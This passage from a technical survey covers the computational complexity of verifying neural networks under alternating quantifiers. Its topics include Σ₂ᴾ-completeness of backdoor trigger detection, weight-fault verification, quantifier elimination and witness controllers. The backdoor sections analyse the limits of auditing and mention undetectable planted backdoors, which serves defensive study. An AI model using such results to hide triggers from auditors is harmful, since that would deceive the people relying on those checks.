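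The same limit applies if the verifier also returns a satisfying input, because an algorithm can find one using only yes-or-no answers. It fixes each ReLU unit in turn as active or inactive, keeping the query satisfiable, and then solves a linear program to find the input. This takes about one extra query per unit.

Arora and Barak prove that Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve by guessing and querying an NP oracle. For a backdoor, the algorithm guesses a patch and uses one query to check that the patch works on every input. A Pᴺᴾ algorithm has the same oracle but has to find the patch without guessing.

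Now suppose that some algorithm in Pᴺᴾ decides whether a network has a trigger. The collapse follows in a few steps:

- Every problem in Σ₂ᴾ reduces to trigger detection, so every problem in Σ₂ᴾ is in Pᴺᴾ.
- An ordinary algorithm can reverse its final answer, so every problem in Π₂ᴾ is in Pᴺᴾ too.
- Everything in Pᴺᴾ is also in Σ₂ᴾ, because an algorithm that may guess does not have to. Hence Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are the same class.
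- A problem on the third level has the form ∃∀∃. Since the two classes are equal, one can replace its inner ∀∃ by ∃∀, which gives ∃∃∀. The two neighbouring "there exists" merge, and the problem is back on the second level.

The same replacement works at every higher level, so the polynomial hierarchy collapses to Pᴺᴾ. This argument applies to every other property that is complete for Σ₂ᴾ or Π₂ᴾ.

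Nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Arora and Barak present this conjecture as a natural generalisation of P ≠ NP, and it is a stronger claim. If P = NP, then every level of the hierarchy equals P, and alternating properties have polynomial-time algorithms that need no verifier. An unconditional proof that polynomially many existential queries cannot detect triggers would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The proof that trigger detection is complete does not depend on any conjecture.

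### What the worst case leaves out

The proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, which nobody would train to recognise images. They show that no method with few queries works on every network. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they choose their networks without regard to how often similar ones arise. But they point out that formulas with the prefix ∃∀ are in practice much harder to solve than formulas with "there exists" alone, and they conjecture that the same is true of networks. This is an argument by analogy, and trained networks may be easier to verify.

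Wurm compares his theorem with a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how to plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Neither result implies the other. The 2022 result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on one particular way of planting the backdoor, but it covers networks that an attacker could supply. A worst-case theorem does not guarantee that the hard cases include such networks.

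The limit on the number of queries also matters, because an auditor with a finite list of pixel values can try every patch, using one query for each. If a pixel has 16 grey levels, a patch of 4 pixels has 16⁴ = 65,536 forms, and at one second per query the search takes about 18 hours. A patch of 9 pixels has 16⁹ forms, about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, and the search takes more than 2,000 years. The theorem depends on letting the patch size grow with the problem. If patches always have 9 pixels with 16 grey levels each, the number of queries is the same for every network, so trying them all counts as polynomial even though it is impractical.

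Finally, a method may answer some cases and leave others undecided. Existing backdoor scanners propose likely triggers and test them, and a trigger that passes an exact test is genuine. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, Wurm's theorem rules out a scanner that uses polynomially many existential queries and is always right when it reports that no trigger exists.

### Triggers with real values

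If the pixels of the patch may take any real value, the problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ by Sontag's theorem, but Wurm's reduction no longer works. At u = ½, both u and ¬u have the value 0, so the patch need not make either one true. Wurm's example is the single clause (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u), which is true for u = 0 and u = 1 but has the value 0 at u = ½. This is below the threshold of ½, so the network seems to have a trigger although the formula has no solution.

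This also happens with less artificial formulas, such as the clauses (u ∨ v) and (¬u ∨ ¬v), again with the last literal repeated and a threshold of 1.5.

| Patch | M at v = 0 | M at v = 1 | Below 1.5 for every v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| u = 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| u = ½ | 1 | 1 | yes |

Any value of u strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 is a trigger here, so whether this network has a backdoor depends on the palette. It has no backdoor if pixels can only be black or white, but adding a medium grey to the palette creates one.

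Wurm concludes that a hardness proof for real-valued triggers would have to defeat this strategy, and he lists the problem as open. A penalty for values in between appears to be enough. For each pixel u of the patch, add

m · max(0, 1 − |2u − 1|)

to the first output. The penalty is 0 at u = 0 and u = 1 and rises to m at u = ½, and ReLU units can compute it. A trigger made of 0s and 1s pays nothing and still works.

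We still have to show that values between 0 and 1 no longer help. Suppose that rounding a real-valued patch to 0s and 1s gives a patch that is not a trigger. Then some v, together with the rounded patch, satisfies all m clauses. Let d be the largest value of max(0, 1 − |2u − 1|) among the pixels of the original patch. On that v, each clause still has a value of at least 1 − d, so M is at least m − md. The penalty is at least md, so the first output is at least m. This is above m − ½, so the original patch is not a trigger either. In the table, u = ½ would now give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 1. If this argument is correct, real-valued trigger detection is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The idea is plausible, since the NP-hardness proof that Alsmann and colleagues retell also includes a part that detects inputs other than 0 and 1.

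Wurm also leaves open whether universal vulnerability, the property that a classifier is robust nowhere in a region, is Π₂ᴾ-hard. Marro and Lombardi come close to an answer in their study of a defence that rejects any input with an adversarial example nearby. To get past this defence, an attacker needs an altered input that is robust and has a different class from the original. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an input exists is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even if all inputs have a fixed number of digits.

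A network fails to be universally vulnerable if some input in the region is robust. Deciding whether such an input exists is the attacker's problem without the requirement that its class differ from the original input's. This requirement makes no difference in Marro and Lombardi's network, where the original input has class 1 and every box of the relevant size contains a point of class 0, so any robust input must have a different class from the original. Universal vulnerability is therefore Π₂ᴾ-hard for inputs with a fixed number of digits. The proof does not carry over directly to real inputs, because the network has to detect when a coordinate is exactly ½. ReLU units can do this if there is a smallest gap between neighbouring values, but on the real line their outputs change continuously. A penalty might help here too.

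### Unknown weights

Wurm also considers faults in the memory that stores the weights, such as bit flips or the imprecision of analogue chips. The question is then whether some weights within the given tolerances, together with some input, make the output unsafe:

∃θ ∃x: N_θ(x) is unsafe.

This formula has only one kind of quantifier, but a standard verifier cannot decide it because unknown weights multiply unknown values.

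Even a tiny network can have requirements that only irrational weights satisfy. Suppose its input is fixed at 1 and two edges with weights a and b lead from it, so that their ends carry the values a and b. Another edge, also with weight b, takes the value a and produces ab. If we require that a + a = b and ab = 1, then 2a² = 1, so a is 1/√2, about 0.707, and b is √2. No fractions solve these equations, so a finite list of digits cannot serve as the certificate. A linear program with fractions as coefficients never has this problem.

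The relevant class is ∃ℝ, which contains the problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm proves that the fault problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks without any ReLU, whose units pass on their weighted sums. With fixed weights, all the usual verification problems for such networks are in P. The fault problem remains ∃ℝ-complete when the tolerances shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights. The proof needs weights that occur on two edges, like b above. Convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, reuse weights in this way. The question is open for networks in which each weight occurs only once.

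Wurm describes such problems as leaving the polynomial hierarchy. A more cautious claim is that ∃ℝ contains NP and is not known to lie in any level of the hierarchy. Engineers cannot certify a network against these faults by adding the weights as variables to an ordinary query. Wurm notes that no other translation into a polynomial-size mixed-integer linear program can work either, unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

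Alternating quantifiers over real vectors, with constraints that may be polynomials, gives a second hierarchy. *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (2025) defines its levels by the number of quantifiers, as in the ordinary hierarchy. Repairing a network by changing a few weights has the form ∃θ ∀x. This problem is on the second level of the real hierarchy if the new weights can be any real numbers in a given range, and in Σ₂ᴾ if they come from a finite grid. Repair tools often search over continuous weights and round the result, which Wurm regards as switching from one problem to the other.

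Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022), in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals*, identify complete problems for the second level of the real polynomial hierarchy. Among other problems, they study the Hausdorff distance between two sets defined by polynomial inequalities. The tolerant version of non-interference also bounds a Hausdorff distance, but it is in Π₂ᴾ because everything in it is linear. Wurm conjectures that it is Π₂ᴾ-complete.

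### Numbers with finitely many digits

Computers store rounded numbers. Whether this makes the problem finite and therefore easier depends on how the problem specifies the number of bits.

Suppose first that all the network's numbers are written out in a given format. Tesla's Autopilot hardware, for example, runs networks with 8-bit numbers, as Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić mention in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020). An input in such a format is a short string, and it can serve as the certificate for an existential query because the checker only has to run the network on it. Alsmann and colleagues prove that a single such query remains NP-complete.

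Quantifier alternation still raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy in this setting. A property with the prefix ∃∀ now has two blocks of polynomial-length strings followed by a polynomial-time check, so it is in Σ₂ᴾ by definition. Wurm's reduction still works under rounding if the inputs stay between 0 and 1. It multiplies only by 1 and 2, uses no fraction finer than ½ in its biases, and produces totals of at most m, so a few more than log₂ m bits are enough to compute everything exactly. Trigger detection is therefore Σ₂ᴾ-complete for such networks as well.

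However, Henzinger and colleagues show that a single query can be PSPACE-hard if the problem gives the number of bits as a numeral. The numeral 1,048,576 has only seven digits, but an input with that many bits is far longer than the description of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy and is also the class obtained by allowing any number of alternations over short strings.

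The proof stores a reply to each value of the "for all" variables in one long number. For the statement "for every bit u there is a bit v that differs from u", the constant 01 lists the two values of u, and the unknown input is a two-bit number V whose bits are the replies to u = 0 and u = 1. The output condition is that V differs from 01 in both places. V = 10 meets it, so a search for one input decides a ∀∃ statement. If v had to be chosen before u, both bits of V would have to be equal, and no V would work. With k bits under "for all", V needs 2ᵏ bits, but the number 2ᵏ can be written in only k + 1 binary digits.

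Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the extra difficulty. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the rounded networks, since the conditions on the output are only NP-complete by themselves. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the conditions, which refer to individual bits instead of using linear inequalities. The results in their paper show that the extra difficulty requires both a bit-level condition and a number of bits given as a numeral. With both, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, in which the point always stands in the same place. It is NP-complete if the conditions are linear or the numbers are written out.

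One query this powerful can decide any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection with a finite palette, so alternating "for all" and "there exists" over short strings adds nothing. This does not contradict the collapse argument, because that argument assumes that a query is in NP. Neither paper classifies the case in which "for all" and "there exists" both range over the very long numbers themselves rather than short strings. Even a single query is not fully understood for general floating-point numbers, where the position of the point varies. Alsmann and colleagues place it between PSPACE and NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long.

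## Eliminating the inner quantifier exactly

The hardness results limit what polynomially many existential queries can do, but an algorithm with more time can decide every alternating property of a ReLU network. Bollig's translation turns the property into a sentence of linear real arithmetic. This logic allows quantifier elimination, which means an algorithm can turn any formula with a quantified variable into an equivalent formula without it. In "for every drift x there is a correction u", eliminating u leaves a condition on x alone that holds for exactly the drifts some correction can repair. One existential query then checks whether every drift in a given range meets the condition.

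### Pairing lower and upper bounds

The simplest method is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which Vehicle already uses on variables outside the network. It sorts the constraints on u into lower bounds and upper bounds. In the running example, N(x, u) ≤ 1 means that −1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1, and u must also lie in [−1, 1]. The lower bounds on u are therefore −1 − x and −1, and the upper bounds are 1 − x and 1. A suitable u exists exactly when no lower bound is greater than any upper bound, since u can then be any number between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. Two bounds of each kind make four pairs:

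| Lower bound | Upper bound | Condition on x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 − x | 1 − x | always true |
| −1 − x | 1 | x ≥ −2 |
| −1 | 1 − x | x ≤ 2 |
| −1 | 1 | always true |

The elimination leaves −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. To decide the property on a range of drifts, we ask whether the range contains an x with x < −2 or x > 2. For [−2, 2] this query is unsatisfiable, so the property holds. For [−2.5, 2.5] it is satisfiable, with x = 2.5 as a counterexample. The elimination does not depend on the range, so we can reuse its result for any other range.

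For longer prefixes, we eliminate the variables one at a time, starting with the innermost. Suppose again that a push w between −0.5 and 0.5 arrives after the correction, so that the property is ∀x ∃u ∀w: |x + u + w| ≤ 1. The sum x + u + w stays within [−1, 1] for every push exactly when −0.5 ≤ x + u ≤ 0.5, which removes w. Pairing the new bounds on u then gives −1.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. In general, we remove "for all w" by rewriting it as "there is no w for which the condition fails". Once every variable is gone, only comparisons between numbers remain, such as −2 ≤ 2, which are easy to check. This proves that linear real arithmetic is decidable.

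Bollig gives another proof, using automata and following an idea of Büchi's. He writes each real number in binary, as a sign, some digits, a point and infinitely many further digits. Several numbers are written on parallel tracks with their points aligned. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads such an infinite word and accepts it if the machine passes through a final state infinitely often. Bollig builds automata that recognise when one number is the sum of two others, when it is a fixed multiple of another, and when it is at most another. To express "or", he takes the union of automata; for "not", he takes the complement; and for "there exists u", he erases the track that holds u. For the running example, one erases the track of u, takes the complement, erases the track of x and takes the complement again. The property is true if the final automaton accepts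 anything, which is easy to test. Erasing a track and then taking a complement may increase an automaton's size exponentially.

### How fast the formulas grow

Fourier–Motzkin elimination has a similar problem. If half of n constraints are lower bounds on the variable being eliminated and half are upper bounds, pairing each lower bound with each upper bound produces n²/4 new constraints. Eliminating four variables this way can turn 16 constraints into 64, then 1,024, then 262,144, then about 17 billion.

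Many of these constraints are redundant, like two of the four in the table. Each constraint that the result needs comes from a different face of the original region, and 16 inequalities define at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 faces. At least three quarters of the 262,144 constraints are therefore unnecessary, but finding out which ones requires solving a linear program for each constraint.

The elimination above started with N written as |x + u|, but a verifier receives a description of the two hidden units. Their values depend on u, so the verifier must eliminate them too to get a condition on x alone. In a fixed activation pattern, each hidden value equals a linear expression in x and u, so the verifier can easily substitute that expression for it. With the first unit on and the second off, the constraints are 0 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, and eliminating u gives −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. With the second on and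 the first off, the result is −2 ≤ x ≤ 1. A drift is repairable if it satisfies either condition, and the two intervals together make up [−2, 2].

A unit is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the ranges considered. With k undecided units, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, each with its own linear piece. Each piece yields a region, and a counterexample has to lie outside all of these regions. With 40 undecided units, there could be about 1.1 trillion regions.

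Bounds that are quick to compute can reduce k. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) divides the inputs into cells and computes an interval for the weighted sum of every unit in each cell. If the interval contains no negative numbers, the unit passes on its weighted sum, and if it contains no positive ones, the unit outputs 0, so neither case needs a split. In the running example, both units are undecided when x ranges over [−2, 2], but on [1, 2] the sum x + u is never negative, so N is x + u and a single elimination is enough. Smaller cells leave fewer units undecided but increase the number of cells.

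A better elimination method can't avoid the growth altogether. If some method always eliminated u and the hidden values in polynomial time, one query would decide any property with the prefix ∀∃, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### Trying out a finite set of expressions

Virtual substitution avoids pairing bounds. *Identifying the Parametric Occurrence of Multiple Steady States for some Biological Networks* (2019) traces it to a 1988 article by Weispfenning on formulas in which the quantified variables occur only linearly. For linear real arithmetic, solvers commonly use a version by Loos and Weispfenning. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) explains that their method collects the expressions to which the formula compares the quantified variable and substitutes them for the variable.

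This works because, for a fixed x, the values of u that satisfy the formula form a union of intervals. The lower end of each interval is either a bound that occurs in the formula or minus infinity, so it is enough to test those ends. In the running example, the candidates are u = −1 − x and u = −1. The first is an allowed correction when −2 ≤ x ≤ 0, and it leaves an error of exactly 1. The second leaves an error of |x − 1|, which is at most 1 when 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. Together they cover [−2, 2] again. If an interval does not include its lower end t, the method tests a point just above t and rewrites each comparison so that no infinitely small number appears in the result.

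With errors limited to 0.5, virtual substitution succeeds where trying only the strongest corrections failed, because its candidates may depend on x. It tests u = −0.5 − x and u = −1. At x = 0, the first candidate is −0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5.

A formula with n constraints has at most n + 1 candidates for each variable, and the result is one copy of the formula per candidate, joined by "or". A second "there exists" can move inside the "or" and apply to each copy separately, and each copy still has only n constraints. Eliminating three variables from a formula with 16 constraints therefore produces at most 17³ = 4,913 copies, and eliminating four produces at most 83,521. The copies for four variables contain at most about 1.3 million constraints in total, compared with the 17 billion from Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

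A "for all" cannot move inside an "or" the way a "there exists" can. When the quantifier changes, the method has to treat all the copies as one formula, and every constraint in that formula supplies candidates for the next variable. According to *Adapting Real Quantifier Elimination Methods for Conflict Set Computation* (2015), the complexity is singly exponential in the number of variables under one kind of quantifier, but doubly exponential in the number of alternations between the two kinds.

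For the property ∀x ∃u, this means that u and all the hidden values belong to one block, and the elimination can stop before x, which the verifier's query handles. The elimination still takes work exponential in the number of hidden values it must remove. A solver can sometimes save work by substituting candidates one at a time, as needed, without completing the elimination.

### Actions that enter linearly

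In the continuous-time barrier condition, the network computes only the barrier function b(x), and the action u enters linearly through the rate of change f(x) + g(x)u. At each state, u must therefore satisfy a set of linear inequalities simultaneously, and there is a compact way to express that no u satisfies them all.

By Farkas' lemma, a system of inequalities Au ≤ c has no solution exactly when the inequalities can be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to give a contradiction, 0 ≤ (a negative number). The multipliers form a vector y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀc < 0. In the running example, N(x, u) ≤ 1 amounts to two linear inequalities. At x = 2.5 they include u ≤ 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the limits on the correction include −u ≤ 1. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so no correction works at this drift.

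Farkas' lemma turns the search for a counterexample from ∃x ∀u into the purely existential ∃x ∃y. It replaces the action u with multipliers y that combine the inequalities into a contradiction at the state x. Fourier–Motzkin elimination lists the useful combinations in advance, whereas with Farkas' lemma the solver searches for one.

However, y multiplies expressions that depend on x, so the new condition is usually nonlinear. The problem is still fairly easy if f is linear and g is constant. Inside one linear piece of the network, the activation pattern and a suitable y then form a short certificate for a counterexample, because once both are fixed, a linear program finds x. Finding such a counterexample is therefore in NP, like a single query, despite the apparent alternation of quantifiers. If the network took u as an input, each activation pattern would have its own inequalities, and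 proving that no action works would require multipliers for all of them.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, built a verifier on this idea. Let w be the gradient of b on one linear piece. At a state on the boundary b(x) = 0, some allowed action must keep b from falling:

w·f(x) + w·g(x)u ≥ 0.

For a single control limited to [−1, 1], the multipliers can be worked out by hand. A boundary state in this piece is a counterexample exactly when w·f(x) + |w·g(x)| < 0, meaning that even full control in the better direction is too weak. With several controls and arbitrary linear limits, the verifier searches for the multipliers.

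The places where linear pieces meet need separate treatment, since b has no gradient there. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two state variables and a control of unlimited strength:

x₁′ = x₁ + u,  x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,  b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

Here x₁′ and x₂′ are rates of change, and four ReLU units are enough to compute b. The region b ≥ 0 is a diamond. On each of its four sides, some control keeps the state from leaving. But just to the right of the top corner the control must be about −5 or less, and just to the left it must be about 5 or more. At the corner, x₂ rises at rate 5 whatever the control is, so the state leaves the diamond. Checking only the four sides would therefore certify an unsafe region.

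### Network sizes and running times

The verifier first finds the linear pieces that the boundary b(x) = 0 passes through, using bounds to discard the rest, and then checks each piece and each place where pieces meet. Two of the test problems had a free action. In one, an uncrewed aircraft steers around a tree trunk by changing its rate of turn. In the other, a spacecraft with one control for each of the three directions has to stay close to another spacecraft.

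| Problem | State variables | Units per hidden layer | Pieces on the boundary | Time to find them | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 (one layer) | 5,695 | 170 s | 16 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64 (two layers) | 6,545 | 11,730 s | 18 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 16 (several layers) | 32,937 | 1,262 s | 501 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32 (several layers) | 207,405 | 12,108 s | 1,798 s |

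A network with 128 units could in principle have 2¹²⁸ activation patterns, so 5,695 is very few. Even so, finding the pieces took most of the time in every row, and handling "there is an action" on each piece took comparatively little time. For the aircraft networks, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and dReal had not finished after six hours. They could not be applied to the spacecraft, because they needed an explicit formula for the controller and there was none.

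Requiring only that some action exists can also avoid false alarms. One of the aircraft networks failed when dReal checked it together with a particular steering rule. At the state where it failed, the rule made b fall at a rate of 1.30, but with no steering b would have risen slightly. The steering rule therefore caused the failure, and the barrier function was sound at that state.

A year later, two of the same researchers helped develop a faster successor, *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). It adds a training penalty on boundaries that cross many linear pieces. For one spacecraft network, this reduced the number of pieces from over 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the certified region. SEEV also tries simple sufficient conditions first, such as whether doing nothing is safe, and solves the full problem only if they fail. It verified an aircraft network with 128 units in 20.6 seconds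 and a spacecraft network with four layers of 8 units in 60 seconds, compared with 207 and 299 seconds for the earlier method. These networks are tiny by image-recognition standards, and the paper describes higher-dimensional systems as still challenging.

The 2023 method is exact only if the optimiser finds the true optimum of every nonlinear problem, which it often does not, as Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. When they ran the 2023 method on seven networks for a system with two state variables, it verified five and was inconclusive on the other two, which their own method proved invalid. On systems with more variables, the 2023 method either returned "unknown" or ran out of memory.

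Their method is faster mainly because it checks single pieces and skips most of the places where pieces meet. If n pieces meet at a point, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten pieces. But their systems have no free action, so each state has one direction of movement and there is no "there exists" to eliminate. The shortcut does not carry over directly to systems with a choice of action. In the diamond example, every side passes with its own action, but the corner fails. Even without a choice of action, one system with six state variables and a network of only 24 hidden units took 31,113 seconds, or nearly nine hours.

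### Smooth activation functions

All these methods rely on the network being piecewise linear. Suppose that we replace ReLU in the running example by softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ). The output is then

ln(2 + e^(x+u) + e^(−x−u)),

which is never below ln 4, about 1.39. If errors up to 1.5 count as safe, eliminating u by hand shows that the controller can repair x exactly when

|x| ≤ 1 + arcosh(e^1.5/2 − 1),

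where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The right-hand side is about 1.68. A computer can calculate it to any number of digits, which settles the property for every range that does not end exactly there. In more complicated formulas, it can be very hard to tell whether two expressions of this kind are equal or differ by a minute amount.

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Bollig's notes still list the question as open. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) connect neural network verification to this question in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They consider networks with the activation functions ReLU, the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), the hyperbolic tangent tanh, and NLReLU, which is ln(1 + ReLU(z)). An algorithm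 that answers every existential query about such networks exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One direction is straightforward, since the exponential function can express all four activation functions. For example, y = σ(z) means that y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues recover the logarithm from the activation functions. For z between 0 and 1,

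ln z = σ⁻¹(z) − 2 tanh⁻¹(z) + NLReLU(z),

and for z ≥ 1, ln z is NLReLU(z − 1). Running a logarithm backwards gives the exponential function, and adding logarithms gives multiplication. The proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid or tanh units, it shows just that a positive answer to Tarski's question would provide an algorithm.

Wilkie proved that every formula with the exponential function, whatever its quantifiers, has an equivalent formula with only "there exists". An alternation can therefore always be removed in principle, but Isac and colleagues know of no effective way to find the equivalent formula. They get around this by using a restricted exponential function, for which Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find such a formula. As a result, an algorithm for existential queries about networks with these four activation functions would also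 decide their alternating properties. Alternation does not affect whether an algorithm exists, though it may make the problem much slower to solve.

Practical tools for smooth networks therefore give up some exactness. dReal allows a small numerical error, so a violation it reports may not be real. Vertovec and colleagues replace the barrier condition with linear bounds that are sufficient but not necessary. Tolerating errors also changes the complexity of the problem. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several smooth activation functions, including the Gaussian and arctan, whereas a robust version of the problem is NP-complete for all the usual ones. But a tolerance can change the answer at the edge of the safe range. In the original running example, a verifier that treats an error of 1.01 as 1 would accept the drifts in [−2.01, 2.01], although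 no correction brings the error at 2.01 down to 1.

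## Supplying a witness function in place of "there exists"

Quantifier elimination works out every drift that some correction can repair. Often, though, an engineer already has a rule for choosing the correction, such as a trained controller, and only needs to show that the rule works. Let φ(x, u) be the condition that u is an allowed correction and N(x, u) ≤ 1. Instead of proving ∀x ∃u φ(x, u), the engineer picks a function g and tries to prove

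∀x φ(x, g(x)).

The function g is a witness function, which logicians call a Skolem function. It replaces "there exists", so only "for all" is left and a verifier can search for a counterexample in the usual way.

If g is a ReLU network, N(x, g(x)) is a ReLU network too. Two extra units per layer carry x past the layers of g, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Even a tool that accepts only one network can therefore check the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* similarly combines a controller, a model of the system and a certificate into one function of the state for the verifier to check.

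In the running example, take g(x) = −x/2. For x in [−2, 2], this correction stays within [−1, 1], and the error is |x/2|, which is at most 1. No x puts the correction out of range or the error above 1, so the query for such an x is unsatisfiable and the safety property holds. With g(x) = 0, the query is satisfiable because the error at x = 2 is 2, but the safety property still holds.

### What each answer proves

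If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the original property is proved, since g(x) is the required u for every x. A "satisfiable" result shows only that g fails at some x, which the verifier returns. A second query can then fix that x and look for any u that works. For g(x) = 0, which fails at x = 2, the second query finds u = −1, so the property still holds at that x. On the wider range [−2.5, 2.5], g(x) = −x/2 fails at x = 2.5, where no u works, so the property is false on that range. When the second query finds a u, the engineer can use it to improve g and try again, which leads to counterexample-guided search.

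A suitable g exists whenever the property is true. If every x has at least one good u, one can choose a good u for each x, and the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, guarantees that these choices form a function even if no rule describes them. Hence

∀x ∃u φ(x, u) is equivalent to ∃g ∀x φ(x, g(x)),

where g ranges over all functions. The "there exists" is still present, but it now stands in front and ranges over functions. The engineer removes it by naming one.

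Linear real arithmetic does not need the axiom. For each x, the good values of a bounded u form intervals, as in virtual substitution, so we can define a witness function by taking the midpoint of the lowest interval. In the running example, the good corrections run from −1 to 1 − x if x is positive and from −1 − x to 1 if x is negative. The midpoint is −x/2 in both cases.

Such a rule may have an enormous number of pieces. If every true ∀∃ property had a witness network of polynomial size, an algorithm could guess the network and check it with one query. Every problem in Π₂ᴾ would then be in Σ₂ᴾ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. So unless the hierarchy collapses, some true properties have only witnesses that are too large to be practical. For example, if a network has no backdoors, then for every patch there is an image on which the attacker's class loses,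 but there may be no compact rule for finding that image.

### A true property that no network can witness

Size is not the only difficulty. Let x range over [−1, 1], and require u ≥ 1 when x > 0 and u ≤ −1 when x < 0, with no requirement at x = 0. For example, a car might have to pass an obstacle on the left or right, depending on where the obstacle lies. Every x has a u that meets the requirement, so the property is true.

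No continuous function g can be a witness. If g were one, then g(x) ≥ 1 for every x just above 0, so continuity would give g(0) ≥ 1. Continuity from the left would likewise give g(0) ≤ −1, which is a contradiction. A ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, as *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) notes, so no ReLU network of any size is a witness. Sigmoid and tanh networks are also continuous, so they fail too.

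A network can come close with the function that equals 99x, cut off at −1 and 1, which fails only at nonzero x between −1/99 and 1/99. Larger weights shrink this interval but never eliminate it. Adding a tolerance to the requirement can remove the remaining failures. For example, we could measure the violation by the smaller of x and 1 − u for positive x, and by the smaller of −x and u + 1 for negative x, so that a bad action near 0 counts for little. The violation then never exceeds 0.01. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, and it is not acceptable when the car drives straight into the obstacle.

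A learned witness generally needs some slack. The running example has a continuous witness, −x/2, but no slack at the ends of the range. At x = 2 the only good correction is exactly −1, so a trained controller that outputs −0.999 fails, with an error of 1.001. If the limit on the error were 1.1, any allowed correction within 0.1 of −x/2 would work.

### Pieces and lists of candidates

One remedy for the jump is to use a different function on each part of the range. In the obstacle example, u = −1 works on [−1, 0] and u = 1 works on [0, 1], so two queries prove the property. The engineer has to know where to cut. (Cutting the range into many small regions, with one constant action for each, is a method in its own right.)

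Joining several candidates with "or" makes the cut unnecessary:

∀x: φ(x, g₁(x)) or φ(x, g₂(x)) or … or φ(x, gₖ(x)).

As with the controller that had only three settings, one query can search for an x at which every candidate fails. In the obstacle example, no such x exists for the constants 1 and −1. The candidates can also be whole controllers, each good in different situations. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for all the alternatives side by side and accepts a region of inputs as soon as the bounds prove that one alternative holds throughout it. Otherwise it splits the region and tries again. Such a proof shows that in every state at least one candidate is safe, but the finished system still needs a supervisor to pick a safe one.

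Sometimes checking a finite list of candidate actions is exact. If the action u enters linearly and the allowed actions form a polytope (a region with flat sides, such as a box), then the best action at any state is at one of the corners. The tutorial uses this to check control barrier functions. A barrier function is valid if and only if, at every state in the region it is meant to protect, the action at some corner satisfies the barrier condition. When each control has separate limits, three controls give 8 corners and twenty give over a million.

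### Trained controllers

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train two networks together. The first is a controller that picks the action, and its last layer keeps the action within the machine's limits. The second computes a Lyapunov function V, which serves as evidence that the controller works. The underlying existence claim is that from every state in a region, some course of action brings the system to rest at a target. Since the controller supplies the actions, two conditions on single states remain. V must fall under the chosen action, except in a small set around the target, and no path may leave the box of states under study. The proof shows that every path enters the small set and stays there.

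Training starts on a small box, which grows as simulated paths that reach the target stray further out. A second stage then trains the networks on states that violate the conditions. The strength of the resulting evidence depends heavily on the number of state variables:

| System | State variables | Evidence that the controller works | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three others | 2 | proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
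| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | proof that paths never leave a smaller set; otherwise a search that found no violation | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | over a million simulated paths, all of which reached the target | none |

On the systems with two variables, the older solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. It returned no answer for the cart.

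Simulation was a much weaker test than proof. When Li and colleagues left out the second training stage, all the cart controllers passed the simulation test and none passed verification. With twelve variables, every simulated path reached the target, but a longer search often still found states at which V does not fall. Such a state refutes the pair of networks, but the fault may lie with V alone.

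The study also illustrates that a witness can fail even where the system has a good action available. For the pendulum with the larger torque limit, the certified region had an average volume of 2,946, against 487 for the best earlier method. (The earlier methods treat time as a series of steps, so the comparison is not exact.) Most states in the larger region had a good action all along, but the earlier controllers and certificates did not cover them.

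### Learned inverses and recourse generators

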